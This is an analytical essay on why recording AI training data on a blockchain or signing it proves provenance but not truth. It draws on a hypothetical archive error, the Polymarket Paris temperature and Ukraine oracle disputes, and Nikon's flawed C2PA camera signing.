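# Why recording data permanently does not make it true for AI training

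## What a permanent record can and cannot prove

AI models such as chatbots and image classifiers learn from a training corpus, a collection of text, images or other data that can contain billions of items. Errors in the corpus can reappear in the model's output, and anyone who can alter the corpus can alter the model. Developers and their customers therefore have good reason to want the data's provenance, which is the history of who or what made each item, when, and how anyone changed it afterwards. A blockchain is one tool for keeping this history. It is a record shared by many computers, and participants can add entries that nobody can in practice remove.

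Some people go further and say that putting training data on a blockchain makes the resulting AI trustworthy. Kilroy, in *How to build trust in AI with blockchain technology*, an undated article on IBM's website, proposes blockchain as a "trail of truth" for the data in AI systems. Kilroy runs a company that sells businesses a way to authenticate data before feeding it to an AI system, so the article is partly an advertisement. But the worry behind it is real. The company was building a phone app that describes blind people's surroundings to them, and wanted to be sure that no intruder could change the dataset.

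Kilroy also co-wrote a book on the subject, so its opening chapter, O'Reilly's *Why Build a Blockchain Truth Machine for AI?*, is not an independent second opinion. Kilroy and the other co-authors define their "truth machine" as a tamper-evident ledger and expect it to bring "a single source of truth" to AI. Their proposal is narrower than the name suggests, because the questions they set for the machine, including "Who wrote your code?" and "Can we turn you off?", concern the origin and control of an AI system rather than facts about the world. They also accept the rule of "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that a model trained on unsound data will be unsound.

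Zoldi and Levine (2025) make the case more recently in *Using Blockchain to Build Customer Trust in AI*, which describes how the credit-scoring company FICO manages the development of its models on a blockchain. They report faster innovation and fewer support problems, and they emphasize auditability, meaning that someone can later reconstruct how a model was developed. All of these claims could be correct even if the data were wrong.

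A permanent record prevents data from being altered after they are recorded, but it does not correct data that were already bad.

### A false record that passes every check

In a hypothetical case, a clerk at a county archive types "the bridge opened in 1932", but it opened in 1933. The clerk copied the date from an engineer's plan, and winter floods had delayed the work. The archive wants to add the record to a public dataset and to do it properly.

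The clerk's software first computes a hash of the file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. In the O'Reilly chapter's example, a block that holds a picture of sunshine in a clear sky has a hash beginning 4BCD7792. After someone swaps in a cloudy sky, the hash begins 191166F7. Comparing the two strings reveals the swap but not what the weather was that day. The strings would differ even if the cloudy picture were the accurate one. Likewise, if a colleague later corrects 1932 to 1933 in the stored bridge record, the hash no longer matches.

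Comparing hashes also doesn't show whether two texts mean the same thing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a tiny change of wording gives a training text a very different hash, even if the meaning stays the same. For example, "The bridge opened in 1932" and "In 1932 the bridge opened" have unrelated hashes.

The archive then signs the hash digitally, using a pair of keys, one secret and one public. Its software combines the secret key with the hash to produce a code, called the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the code matches both the hash and that key. Content Credentials, the signed histories that some cameras attach to photographs, rely on the same step. The signature proves only which key signed the sentence, so it identifies the archive as the signer only if nobody has stolen the secret key and the reader has the right public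 one.

The date on the clerk's computer proves little, because the clerk can set it. The archive therefore sends the hash to an outside service, which adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together to create a trusted timestamp. If the timestamp is 10:14 on 3 March 2026, the record existed by then. The clerk may have typed it a minute or a decade earlier, and the timestamp does not show when the bridge opened.

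Finally, the archive submits the signed record to an append-only log, such as a blockchain. In the simplest design, each block of entries contains the hash of the block before it, so rewriting an old block breaks its link to the next. Many participants hold copies. Someone could still damage a single copy, but the damage would show, which is why Kilroy and the other co-authors prefer "tamper-evident" to any stronger term.

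*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) is an internet standard for logs of signed statements. It requires that nobody can modify, delete or reorder entries, that everyone with access sees the same entries in the same order, and that auditors can rerun the checks the operator made on each entry.

The operator gives the archive a receipt, which contains a short proof that the record is in the log. In a sample receipt Birkholz and colleagues print, the log has eight entries and the proof consists of three hashes. The reader hashes the record, combines the result with the first of the three hashes, hashes again, and repeats this with the other two. The final value represents the whole log. If it equals the value the operator signed, the record is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so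 about twenty are enough for a million entries.

A developer who downloads the record can now check all of it:

- The hash of the file matches the hash in the log.
- The archive's public key fits the signature.
- The timestamping service's public key fits the timestamp.
- The three hashes in the receipt lead to the value that the operator signed.

The bridge opened in 1933, but the clerk typed a different year, and the record still passes every check. A record with the correct year would also have passed, so the checks cannot help anyone tell a true record from a false one.

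The clerk's mistake entered the log even though no one skipped a step. Under the standard, the operator identifies the sender, verifies the signature, applies a published registration policy, adds the entry and returns the receipt. The operator need not be able to read the statement, since the issuer may encrypt it or submit only a hash. An operator may also impose extra checks on particular kinds of content. For example, the operator of a log of bridge records could require a newspaper clipping with each entry. Whoever read the clipping would then probably catch the clerk's mistake.

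### Five questions in place of one

Asking whether a piece of data is "verified" runs together five questions that have different answers:

1. Has anyone changed the record since its maker recorded it?
2. Who made it?
3. Was it right when they made it?
4. Is anything missing?
5. Will a model trained on it answer truly?

Hashes and logs deal with change, and deal with it very well. Signatures deal with authorship, subject to the safety of the keys.

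*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for signed claims such as digital diplomas, states that verifying a credential does not imply that its claims are true. Whoever receives a credential has to decide which issuers to trust for which claims. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for training data. The system it describes proves that a published dataset is exactly what its publisher intended, down to the number of copies of each row, but it cannot reveal that a label is wrong.

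The check in *Proof-Gated Publication* catches rows that are lost by accident on the way to publication, a fault that otherwise tends to surface only after a model has trained on the damaged table. Deliberate omission is harder to catch. Birkholz and colleagues note that issuers can register some of their statements and withhold others. Suppose the archive also owns the mayor's diary, which gives the right year, but never logs it. A reader who obtains the full list of what the archive registered will not find the diary on it.

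The model's answers are the furthest removed from what the log records, and the log may not even show that a model exists. *Attestream* (2026) describes a ledger for deliveries of machine-learning data, in which a customer who wants to keep receiving data must register the hash of something made from the last batch. The ledger confirms that the customer registered a hash, but not that the hash belongs to a real model trained on those data. A customer who trains nothing can register junk for a small fee each round.

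Some of this disagreement comes from the word "integrity." Computer scientists commonly use it to mean the absence of undetected tampering, and in that sense the 1932 record has perfect integrity. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025), in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, use it to mean also that data are accurate when collected and that nothing important is missing. The record does not meet that broader definition. A vendor can therefore truthfully promise "data integrity" in the narrow sense to a customer who understands it in the broader one.

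### Honesty, truth and authority

The clerk wrote 1932 because he believed it was the right year, so the entry is honest but false, since the correct year is 1933. A clerk who believed the year was 1932 but typed 1933 to mislead a rival historian would be lying, even though the entry would be true.

*A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1990), which predates blockchains, gives precise rules for what a computer may infer from a protected message, including when it may move from a signed statement to the fact stated. In the three rules that matter here, R is the reader, A is the archive, and *p* is the sentence about the bridge.

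- **Message meaning.** If R believes that a certain public key is A's, and sees *p* signed with the matching secret key, then R may believe that A said *p*.
- **Nonce verification.** If R also believes that *p* is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the present exchange began, then R may believe that A believes *p* now. (A nonce is a number or time that the parties include in a message to show that it is new.)
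- **Jurisdiction.** If R believes that A believes *p*, and also believes that A is an authority on *p*, then R may believe *p*.

Only the jurisdiction rule ends with the bridge. The other two end with the archive, with what it said and what it believes. And the jurisdiction rule needs a premise that nothing earlier in the chain delivers. Burrows and colleagues write the premise as "A controls *p*". *A semantics for BAN logic*, a later study of the system (the name comes from the three authors' initials), spells it out:

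A controls *p* = if A believes *p*, then A believes *p* and *p* is true.

In the bridge example, the archive does not control *p* under this definition, because it believes that the bridge opened in 1932 and the bridge did not open in 1932. R's reasoning was valid and R's cryptography was sound, but R ended up with a false belief because one premise, which R had to supply, was false.

A ministry could sign that premise too, by issuing a certificate that the archive is an authority on the dates of bridges. The logic allows this kind of delegation, but R then has to believe that the ministry is an authority on which archives are authorities. If someone else certified the ministry, R would have to make the same kind of assumption about that signer. Burrows and colleagues acknowledge that every analysis starts from initial assumptions, including assumptions about who is trusted for what.

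In practice, authority is a matter of degree. If an archive has correctly dated 95 out of 100 bridges, the dates it gives are good evidence. But somebody has to measure that accuracy by comparing its past entries with other sources, such as newspapers and diaries. R can then use the signature to identify whose track record to apply.

A logged record proves less than the rules suggest, for two reasons. First, the logic assumes honesty. Burrows and colleagues define "said" so that the speaker believed the statement when sending it, and they do not try to deal with untrustworthy speakers. Real signatures carry no such assurance, because a liar's signature also verifies. A developer who collects signed data therefore has to establish the signer's honesty as well as their authority. Second, an old entry is not fresh. An entry from March 2026 that someone reads in 2030 shows that the archive once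 said 1932, but not whether it still does. Permanence does not change that, so a reader has to look for later entries.

### What a record does for honesty

None of this makes the log useless against liars. It takes away three of their usual escapes.

A signer cannot easily deny a statement it has signed. If the archive claims that it never gave 1932, anyone can point to the signature, and the archive can then only argue that somebody stole its key. In the *Attestream* ledger, supplier and customer both sign for each delivery of data, so neither can later claim that the delivery never happened.

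A signer also cannot easily backdate a registration, because the log's operator supplies the time. The archive can still write "compiled in 1934" inside the record, but readers don't have to believe it. The registration time shows only the latest date the record could have been signed, since an issuer can sign in January and register in June. Birkholz and colleagues warn that entries may not appear in the order in which issuers made them.

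A signer who uses the log cannot show 1932 to one reader and 1933 to another without leaving both entries in public view. If the log holds only hashes, the archive could register a hash of each version, wait until historians settle the matter, and then reveal only the version that turned out right. Even so, its list of entries would include one whose contents it never revealed, and a suspicious reader could ask about it.

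The standard states that transparency does not prevent dishonest issuers but "holds them accountable". Accountability probably also makes records somewhat more accurate, because an organisation with a reputation to lose has a reason to check before it signs. This works on people who could have known better and care about being caught, but it helps much less when a careful clerk relies on a misleading plan.

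The archive can correct the clerk's error by registering a new statement about the bridge that supersedes the old one, and other archives can register their own statements. The entry for 1932 stays in the log, however. A developer who copied the log before the correction, or whose software ignores later entries, will train on the wrong year even though all the proofs are valid.

### The reply from blockchain researchers

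Researchers in the field have answered the proponents in general terms. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, an August 2026 survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, includes a chapter on misconceptions, one of which is that blockchains can tell AI-generated content from human work. The researchers argue that a blockchain provides "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth", because it cannot inspect a picture and has to rely on an outside classifier. If the classifier is wrong, the blockchain preserves the error permanently.

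Allen and colleagues make the point about classifiers, but it applies equally to the clerk. They accept the same limit for oracles, the services that bring outside facts onto a blockchain. An oracle can ensure that a report of rain in New York came from a particular website, but not that it rained. They add, reasonably, that a trustworthy source is often a strong proxy for trustworthy data. This is the same jurisdiction premise, which the reader still has to supply.

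The survey also disputes the broader claim, made in an IBM post other than Kilroy's, that recorded provenance makes AI trustworthy. It finds a considerable gap between recorded provenance and trustworthy AI, partly because training data alone do not determine how a model behaves. The survey does describe a valid use of blockchain. An organisation that releases a model for download can publish the model's hash on a blockchain, and users can then compare hashes to confirm that their copy is authentic and unmodified.

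The survey's editors, Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels, have ties to the blockchain industry. Juels is Chief Scientist at Chainlink Labs, an oracle company, and has research support from a programme of the cryptocurrency firm Ripple. The industry and foundation partners of their research group, the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, paid for the work. Such ties would normally lead readers to expect overselling, so the acknowledgement that a blockchain preserves errors just as it preserves facts deserves some extra weight. An oracle company does gain when readers learn that blockchains have no direct access to the outside world, but the survey describes the same limit in oracles. Readers also need not trust the editors, because they can test the argument on the bridge example.

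## Two blockchain bets settled on doubtful facts

A wrong date in an archive does little harm until somebody relies on it, but a blockchain program called a smart contract can pay out money based on a wrong fact within hours. A smart contract can hold the stakes of a bet and pay the winner automatically, but it needs an outside source for the result.

The computers that keep the blockchain cannot look up the result themselves, because they must all reach the same conclusion from the same entries. If each of them checked the temperature in Paris, some would find 18°C and others, a minute later, 19°C. The contract's author therefore names a source in advance, and all the computers accept whatever it provides. That source is called the contract's oracle. Caldarelli (2020), in *Understanding the Blockchain Oracle Problem*, counts even a temperature probe or a person at a keyboard as an oracle.

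### How the oracle problem got its name

Bitcoin developer Mike Hearn wrote in 2011 that Bitcoin's computers cannot measure conditions in the world and so must rely on an oracle. Other early developers thought that bringing in outside facts was "cheating". As far as Caldarelli could establish, the problem got its name from a Reddit user called Dalovindj, who was wondering how to run crowdfunding or gambling on the Bitcoin blockchain and wrote, "I think of it as 'The Oracle Problem'".

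*Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) reviews early attempts at a solution. Oraclize supplied a cryptographic proof that data came from a particular source and that nobody had altered it on the way. The source could still be wrong, and everything still depended on one service. Orisi, a 2014 design, therefore used many reporters instead of one. But its reporters were anonymous, so they could collude, or one person could pose as several. Truthcoin, also from 2014, was meant to make lying unprofitable through rewards and penalties. It was still in development in 2025.

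In a 2020 review, Caldarelli follows the Bitcoin author Andreas Antonopoulos in describing two ways an oracle system can fail. A trustworthy oracle may read false data, or an oracle may misreport true data. The temptation to cause either failure grows with the value of the contract. A Paris thermometer probably gave a trustworthy oracle false data in 2026, and a 2025 vote about Ukraine misreported facts that anyone could check.

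### What AI can and cannot filter

Caldarelli argues that the oracle problem persists because it is "epistemological", meaning it concerns what anyone can know, not only the quality of the engineering. The computers on a blockchain can check a calculation by repeating it, but this doesn't work for a temperature, because it only reproduces the number somebody entered. Better engineering delivers that number more safely, but somebody still has to trust the source.

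According to Caldarelli, adding an AI model to the oracle doesn't remove this dependence, because the model relies on the same outside sources, and users then have to trust the model too.

Caldarelli acknowledges that AI helps. In one prototype the paper describes, an oracle with a learning component detected fraud with 92% accuracy, against 78% for an oracle without one, and wrongly rejected 4% of good data, against 12% in an older network. Researchers working with the oracle company Chainlink had GPT-4 settle 1,660 test questions from Polymarket, a betting site. It got up to 89% right, which leaves at least about 180 without a correct answer. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better, but it would still get a temperature wrong if the web page it relied on was wrong.

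Having several models check one another helps less than it might seem. Caldarelli expects models trained on much the same text to have the same gaps and to fill them with the same invented answers.

Caldarelli writes that AI cannot verify truth "in a cryptographically meaningful way", but that standard is so high that a meteorologist cannot meet it either. Caldarelli partly accepts this, since the paper also describes partial remedies that work well enough in practice, such as a university's signature on its own certificates. It is a position paper without new measurements, so it gives no estimate of how much safer a filtered oracle is. A more modest claim seems correct. A filter finds a suspicious input by comparing it with other data, such as past readings or those from neighbouring stations, and someone has to trust that data.

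### A warm evening at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket's users bet with cryptocurrency on news events, sport and the weather. For each day, the site offers a set of questions about the high temperature in Paris, one for each temperature range, such as whether it will be 18°C. A share in an answer pays one dollar if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong, so a price of 99 cents means traders consider that answer about 99% likely.

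On 15 April 2026, the weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport measured 18.8°C in the late afternoon before the air began to cool. That evening the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in twelve minutes, according to station data in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The station had also recorded a jump of about 4°C on the evening of 6 April, and both jumps set the high for the day. The contracts for those two days drew about $1.4 million in bets in total, each with more than double the usual volume for a Paris temperature contract that month.

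A trader with the username xX25Xx had bet $119 that 18°C would not be the high on 15 April. Other traders were by then more than 99% sure that the temperature would not rise above 18°C, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as cited by the financial news site Oninvest. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) puts the profit at $21,398. If each share paid a dollar, the trader held about 21,500 shares, bought for just over half a cent each.

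The evidence of tampering is circumstantial but strong. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area recorded the spike, and that the winning bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. The trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Other accounts also profited, including one less than 30 days old that won nearly $14,000 from $735 by betting on 21°C for 6 April, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*.

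Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, told DL News that a portable heat source near the sensor's housing would raise the reading by several degrees in a few minutes. He also noticed that the humidity reading fell sharply at about the same time. That makes a simple thermometer fault less likely, because it would probably not have affected the humidity reading. Warming air by 5°C without adding moisture, by contrast, lowers its relative humidity by roughly a quarter.

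Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system, citing both the data and physical findings on one of its instruments. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, a CNN report by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, opens by stating as fact that somebody tampered with the sensor. The investigation had not publicly established that, and on 14 May The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still wrote of "possible tampering". The popular theories about a hair dryer or a lighter come from online forums, and nobody has shown that the trader who won the money warmed the sensor, if anyone did.

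### What went onto the blockchain

Under the rules for the next day's Paris market, which the market tracker Struct reproduces, bets settle on the highest temperature "recorded at the Charles de Gaulle Airport Station". The figure comes from the website Weather Underground, in whole degrees, once the day's data are final. Later revisions don't count. If the rules for 15 April had the same wording, as seems very likely, Météo-France could have struck out the spike a week later without changing who won.

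The blockchain holds the trades, a yes or no for each temperature range, and the payments, but not the station's minute-by-minute readings. Someone who audited only the blockchain would find that 22°C won but could not see the twelve minutes that made it win.

If somebody did use a heat source, each step before the payment was still accurate. The thermometer measured the warm air around it, the station recorded the measurement, the website displayed the record, and the oracle passed it on. A cryptographic signature made inside the sensor would also have been valid, since the number came from that sensor. The mistake was to infer the weather in Paris from a small pocket of air, and no person or machine in the chain was responsible for checking that inference.

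The settlement put no false fact on the blockchain, but only because Polymarket wrote the contract about the highest recorded temperature, not the weather itself. The station did record 22°C after rounding. The market's title, however, described the bet as being on "the highest temperature in Paris".

Hallali, other meteorologists and some of the traders caught the anomaly by looking at neighbouring stations. An AI filter with access to those stations would probably have caught it too. A filter with access only to the Charles de Gaulle feed could have flagged the jump as odd, but it could not have determined whether the weather or the instrument had caused it.

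*Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) reports that Polymarket left the contracts final and refunded nobody. From 19 April, Polymarket used the station at Paris-Le Bourget airport instead. The rules for that day again name a single station and the same website (Struct, *Will the highest temperature in Paris be 18°C on April 19?*). The new thermometer may be harder to reach, but one person who reaches it can still decide the bet.

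### Many reporters and one thermometer

The usual advice to oracle builders is to add reporters, but whether this helps depends on what the reporters read. Suppose a sensor is wrong on a given day with probability 0.1, the nodes (the computers that pass its readings to the blockchain) are honest and never malfunction, and the majority reading is accepted.

| Arrangement | Chance that the majority is wrong |
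|---|---|
| One sensor, one node | 0.1 |
| One sensor, 100 nodes | 0.1 |
| Three independent sensors | 0.028 |
| Five independent sensors | 0.0086 |
| Five independent sensors, all read through a website that is wrong on 2% of days | 0.028 |

With one sensor, the hundred nodes all repeat the same number, so they are all right or all wrong. With three sensors, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail on the same day. The chance that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and the chance that all three fail is 0.1³ = 0.001, for a total of 0.028. With five sensors, at least three have to fail, and the chance of that is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.0086.

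The last row shows how much a shared step can increase the error. If the website gets every sensor's value wrong on 2% of days, the total chance of error is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086, or about 0.028. That is about the same as with three sensors and no shared website, so the two extra sensors give no improvement. Even a thousand sensors read through that website would be wrong on at least 2% of days.

Extra nodes protect against a node that breaks down or an operator who lies. Caldarelli describes how Chainlink's network discards reports that are far from the median. But this kind of filter can backfire when most nodes share a source. If nine nodes had reported 22°C from Charles de Gaulle and a tenth had reported 18°C from a station nearby, the filter would have discarded the tenth report.

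The figures for several sensors also apply only to accidental failures. Someone who wants to cheat a majority of three stations has to warm two of them, which takes perhaps twice the effort of warming one. The majority rule therefore helps against cheating, but much less than it helps against accidents, where the figure is 0.028. Changing what the contract measures may protect it more. A bet on the day's high depends on the single warmest reading, so a cheat needs only a few minutes of access to the sensors. A 5°C spike that lasts twelve minutes raises that hour's average by only 1°C and the day's average by about 0.04°C.

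Oracles for cryptocurrency prices use averages of this kind, called time-weighted average prices, to stop a momentary distortion from triggering payments. But an outlier can be correct, as Caldarelli points out in a preprint of the 2025 paper. An hourly average would also hide a real burst of afternoon heat, so someone who wanted to bet on the day's peak would be betting on an average instead.

### Seven million dollars on a deal that nobody had made

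The sensor at Charles de Gaulle was a single source that few people could check, whereas reporters all over the world were covering the subject of Polymarket's Ukraine market. Traders bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with US President Donald Trump before April 2025. Malwa recounts in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* that the price of "yes" went from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two governments had reached no official agreement.

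Polymarket settles such questions through an oracle called UMA, which works in stages:

1. Anyone may propose an answer by putting down a bond of $750.
2. Anyone else may challenge it.
3. If somebody does, the holders of a cryptocurrency token, also called UMA, vote on the answer, and a holder with more tokens has more votes.

UMA's developers call the oracle "optimistic" because an answer stands if nobody objects.

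The bond is much smaller than the bets. A person who would gain $75,000 from a false "yes" and risks only $750 profits on average if the proposal has more than a 1% chance of being accepted. The scheme therefore depends on people who watch for bad proposals and object to them. Somebody did object in the Ukraine market, but the token holders still voted "yes".

In *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, Web3 Is Going Just Great, a website that collects the cryptocurrency industry's failures, states that one "whale" (a very large holder of a cryptocurrency) cast a substantial number of "yes" votes to sway the result. Malwa reports this more cautiously, as something many users suspected. Neither account gives the holder's share of the vote, so they do not establish that "yes" would have lost without those votes.

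Polymarket conceded that the market had resolved against users' expectations and its own published clarification, in which it had called a "yes" premature. It still refused refunds, saying "this wasn't a market failure".

That position is defensible. Everybody who bet had accepted in advance that a UMA vote would settle disputes, and the vote took place under the rules. If Polymarket overturned votes it disliked, it would become the oracle, and users would be back to trusting one company. On this view, the "yes" on the blockchain is accurate because it means only that UMA's voters chose "yes".

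But the same defence would apply to any answer, including one that a single voter bought. It is also weaker because Polymarket has used its own discretion before. Mealha notes that the company had earlier suspended the resolution of some bets until it clarified the rules. The oracle may have worked as designed and still given the wrong answer, in which case the design is at fault.

### Voting for what others will vote for

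Token votes rely on the hope that voters who want to make money will tell the truth. Caldarelli groups UMA and Truthcoin with the oracles that use stakes, penalties and disputes, and lists "game-theoretic exploits" as a risk for this type of oracle.

Suppose that each voter gains $10 for ending up in the majority and loses $10 for ending up in the minority. One voter knows that the true answer is "no" but thinks that "yes" will win with probability *q*. For this voter:

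- Voting "yes" is worth 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10 dollars on average.
- Voting "no" is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 10 − 20*q* dollars on average.

"Yes" pays better whenever *q* is above one half. The true answer appears in neither formula, so it matters only if it affects what the voter expects others to do.

The payments reward voters for agreeing, whether they agree on a truth or a falsehood. If everyone expects a false majority, nobody gains by being the only one to tell the truth. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because no single voter can do better by changing sides. Telling the truth is also an equilibrium if everyone expects a truthful majority.

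In practice the truthful equilibrium has a large advantage. When the facts are public and clear, as with the winner of a football match, each voter can guess that the others will look them up and vote accordingly, so voters don't need to coordinate. The advantage shrinks when the wording of a question is ambiguous, as "agree to a deal" may have been for some voters, or when one side has a known block of votes.

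If a whale controls 25 of every 100 votes cast and is certain to vote "yes", then "yes" needs only 26 of the other 75 votes, or just over a third. Voters who know this will raise their estimate of *q*, and some who would have voted "no" will switch to avoid the penalty. The whale can thus bring about a "yes" with only a quarter of the votes. An honest voter may still vote "no", but if *q* is 0.9, doing so leaves them $16 worse off on average than voting "yes", so only people who value their honesty at more than $16 a vote will do it.

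Buying votes is profitable when the winnings, multiplied by the chance of changing the result, exceed the cost of getting and using the votes. That cost can be much lower than the price of the tokens, because the buyer can resell them. If honest voters bring tokens worth $10 million, an attacker who starts with none needs slightly more than that. If the attacker can resell at a 5% loss, the attack costs about $500,000 and pays if the bets bring in more. If the fraud halves the token's price, the loss is about $5 million, which few bets in a $7 million market would cover. So UMA's best protection is the chance that its token would collapse after an obvious fraud. A subtle fraud, or one in a market that few people follow, might not lower the price much. An attacker who borrows the tokens doesn't bear the fall in price.

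Bribery can be cheaper still. A briber promises that anyone who votes "yes" and loses will get back the $10 penalty plus $11. A "yes" voter then gains $10 if "yes" wins and $11 if it loses. A "no" voter loses $10 if "yes" wins and gains $10 if it loses. Voting "yes" is better in both cases, so every voter who cares only about money does so. "Yes" wins, and the briber never has to pay. Blockchain developers call this the P + epsilon attack. The briber needs enough money locked up to make the promise believable, and the attack fails if enough voters refuse on principle.

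After the Ukraine vote, Polymarket asked its users for ideas and promised clearer rules, without giving details at the time. Clearer rules would reduce honest disagreement, but they don't change the payments or how votes are weighted. Disputes were still part of the process a year later, when Orrery, a site that tracks prediction markets, showed an active dispute window for a Polymarket weather market that expired on 30 April 2026. The concrete change after the Paris affair was the move to another airport.

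### When contributors label data by vote

Developers often need people to label training data, for instance by marking which photographs show a tumour or which sentences are true. To catch mistakes, they ask several people about each item and keep the majority's answer. Some projects pay contributors for agreeing with the majority, or give more weight to contributors who hold more of the project's tokens. A developer could then put the labels on a blockchain with each contributor's signature.

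Suppose five contributors label the sentence "the bridge opened in 1932" as true or false. All five look it up in the county archive's signed record, which has the wrong year, and mark the sentence as true. The dataset shows a unanimous vote, but all five votes rely on one source, so the label is only as reliable as the archive. The same happens if all five ask the same chatbot. To check that a label rests on independent sources, a developer has to ask contributors where they looked and store their answers with the label.

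A majority can also be wrong more often than a single person. The arithmetic for three and five sensors assumed that each one was right more often than not, but some questions have a popular wrong answer. If each person is wrong with probability 0.6, a majority of three is wrong with probability 0.65 and a majority of five with probability 0.68. Such questions are common in specialist subjects, where developers most need good labels.

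Paying contributors for agreement also rewards them for giving the answer they expect from the majority, even when they think it is wrong. A contributor may recognise that a snake in a photograph is harmless when most people would call it venomous, but will earn more by labelling it "venomous". This requires no bribery, and the resulting labels will look very consistent.

One remedy is for the developer to mix in items whose answers it already knows and pay contributors for getting those right. Caldarelli describes a similar step at Oraichain, a blockchain for AI services, which tests models on benchmark questions before relying on them for real ones. If contributors cannot tell which items are tests, they have a reason to work carefully on all of them. But the developer must get the right answers to the test items from an expert or a measurement, and it learns little about subjects the test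 leaves out. Such testing is one way to build the track record a reader needs before treating a source as an authority.

Unlike a settled bet, a dataset can be revised. Its developer can add corrections when better evidence arrives, and can keep every vote along with the majority's answer so that later users can tell a 3–2 split from a 5–0 one. Météo-France's readings need the same care, because anyone who trains a forecasting model on the station's history will also train on the 21.9°C reading of 15 April unless somebody has marked it as suspect.

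The bets had another safeguard that labelled data usually lack. People lost money on both and complained within days, and some of the Paris traders went through the temperature records themselves. Nobody loses money on the day a contributor enters a wrong label, so a developer who wants such labels found will have to pay somebody to look.

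## The Nikon camera that signed an AI-generated image

A camera can sign a photograph moments after taking it, which leaves much less room for error or interference than a clerk copying a date from an old plan. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members, including Adobe, Google and Microsoft, sets the standard for these signatures. The Leica M11-P became the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Nikon added it in August 2025, and within a month one of its cameras had signed an AI-generated picture.

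### How a camera signs a photograph

A C2PA camera attaches a block of data called a manifest to each photograph. The manifest has three parts (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements about the picture, such as how it was created and with what equipment. The claim ties the assertions to the signer. The claim signature is a digital signature that covers both, so any later change to an assertion will show.

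Every manifest must contain at least two assertions. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other, called the hard binding, contains a hash of the image. Without this hash, someone could copy a valid manifest from one photograph to another.

If an editor later crops the photograph in software that follows the standard, the software writes a new manifest that lists the original as an "ingredient". It also checks the original's credentials and records the result. A history can build up this way over many edits. The prompt given to an image generator can also be an ingredient.

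The camera signs pictures with a secret key, and a certificate links the matching public key to a named holder. Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's online manual, explains that the owner applies for the Nikon Authenticity Service, connects the camera to Nikon's cloud and imports a certificate issued by an outside vendor rather than Nikon. The camera can then record its model, the date and time, and the photographer's name in each picture.

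Anyone can make a certificate with Nikon's name on it, so readers need to know which issuers to trust. C2PA keeps a list of approved certificate authorities, the organisations that issue certificates, and another of approved timestamping services. A program called a validator uses these lists to check a signed picture:

1. The manifest has the required form.
2. The hash in the manifest matches the image.
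3. The signature fits the claim and the public key in the certificate.
4. The certificate comes from an authority on the list.
5. The certificate had not expired when the camera signed.

A validator can also check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, meaning withdrawn it before its expiry date. The standard makes this check optional, and the outcome in Nikon's case depended on it.

According to C2PA, Content Credentials can show whether provenance data are well-formed, untampered and from a trusted signer, but not whether the data are "true".

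### From launch to revocation in under four weeks

Nikon released the feature on 27 August 2025 in a firmware update for its Z6III camera. Nikon (2025) announced that users could now "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera".

Adam Horshack, a photographer who also writes software, found a way around the camera's signing feature within a week. Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) first reported the flaw on 3 September. It was in the multiple exposure mode, which blends several shots into one picture and can use a file already on the memory card as the first shot. The camera signed the blended picture even if that file had come from somewhere else.

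Horshack first got the camera to sign a picture from a second Z6III that had no certificate. Later that month, the camera signed an image of a pug flying an airliner, which Google's Gemini model had generated. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* reproduces Horshack's account, including the report that an online validator accepted the picture.

Because of a design mistake, the camera treated image data from the memory card as if they had come from its own sensor. Horshack therefore did not have to steal a key or break any cryptography. The signature was genuine, and the hash matched the picture.

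The county archive really did write 1932, so its signature correctly identified the source of a false date. The Nikon's signature, however, gave the wrong source for the picture, because the camera's sensor never captured the pug. The signature still proved which camera's key had signed the picture, but Nikon had promised more than that.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported. About two weeks later, it emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate loaded onto a camera between the launch and the suspension.

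Revocation was the right response, but it also affected honest users. Nikon told these early users that the credentials on their images "cannot be used as proof of provenance", with no exception for pictures taken in the ordinary way. Any news photographer who had used the feature honestly in its first week lost the credentials along with Horshack.

### Why the withdrawn certificate still worked

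Suspending the service stopped new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could still sign images as long as its owner kept it disconnected from Nikon's cloud. According to the manual, such a camera continues to show a revoked certificate as valid until it next connects. An honest owner will probably connect it eventually, but a forger has no reason to.

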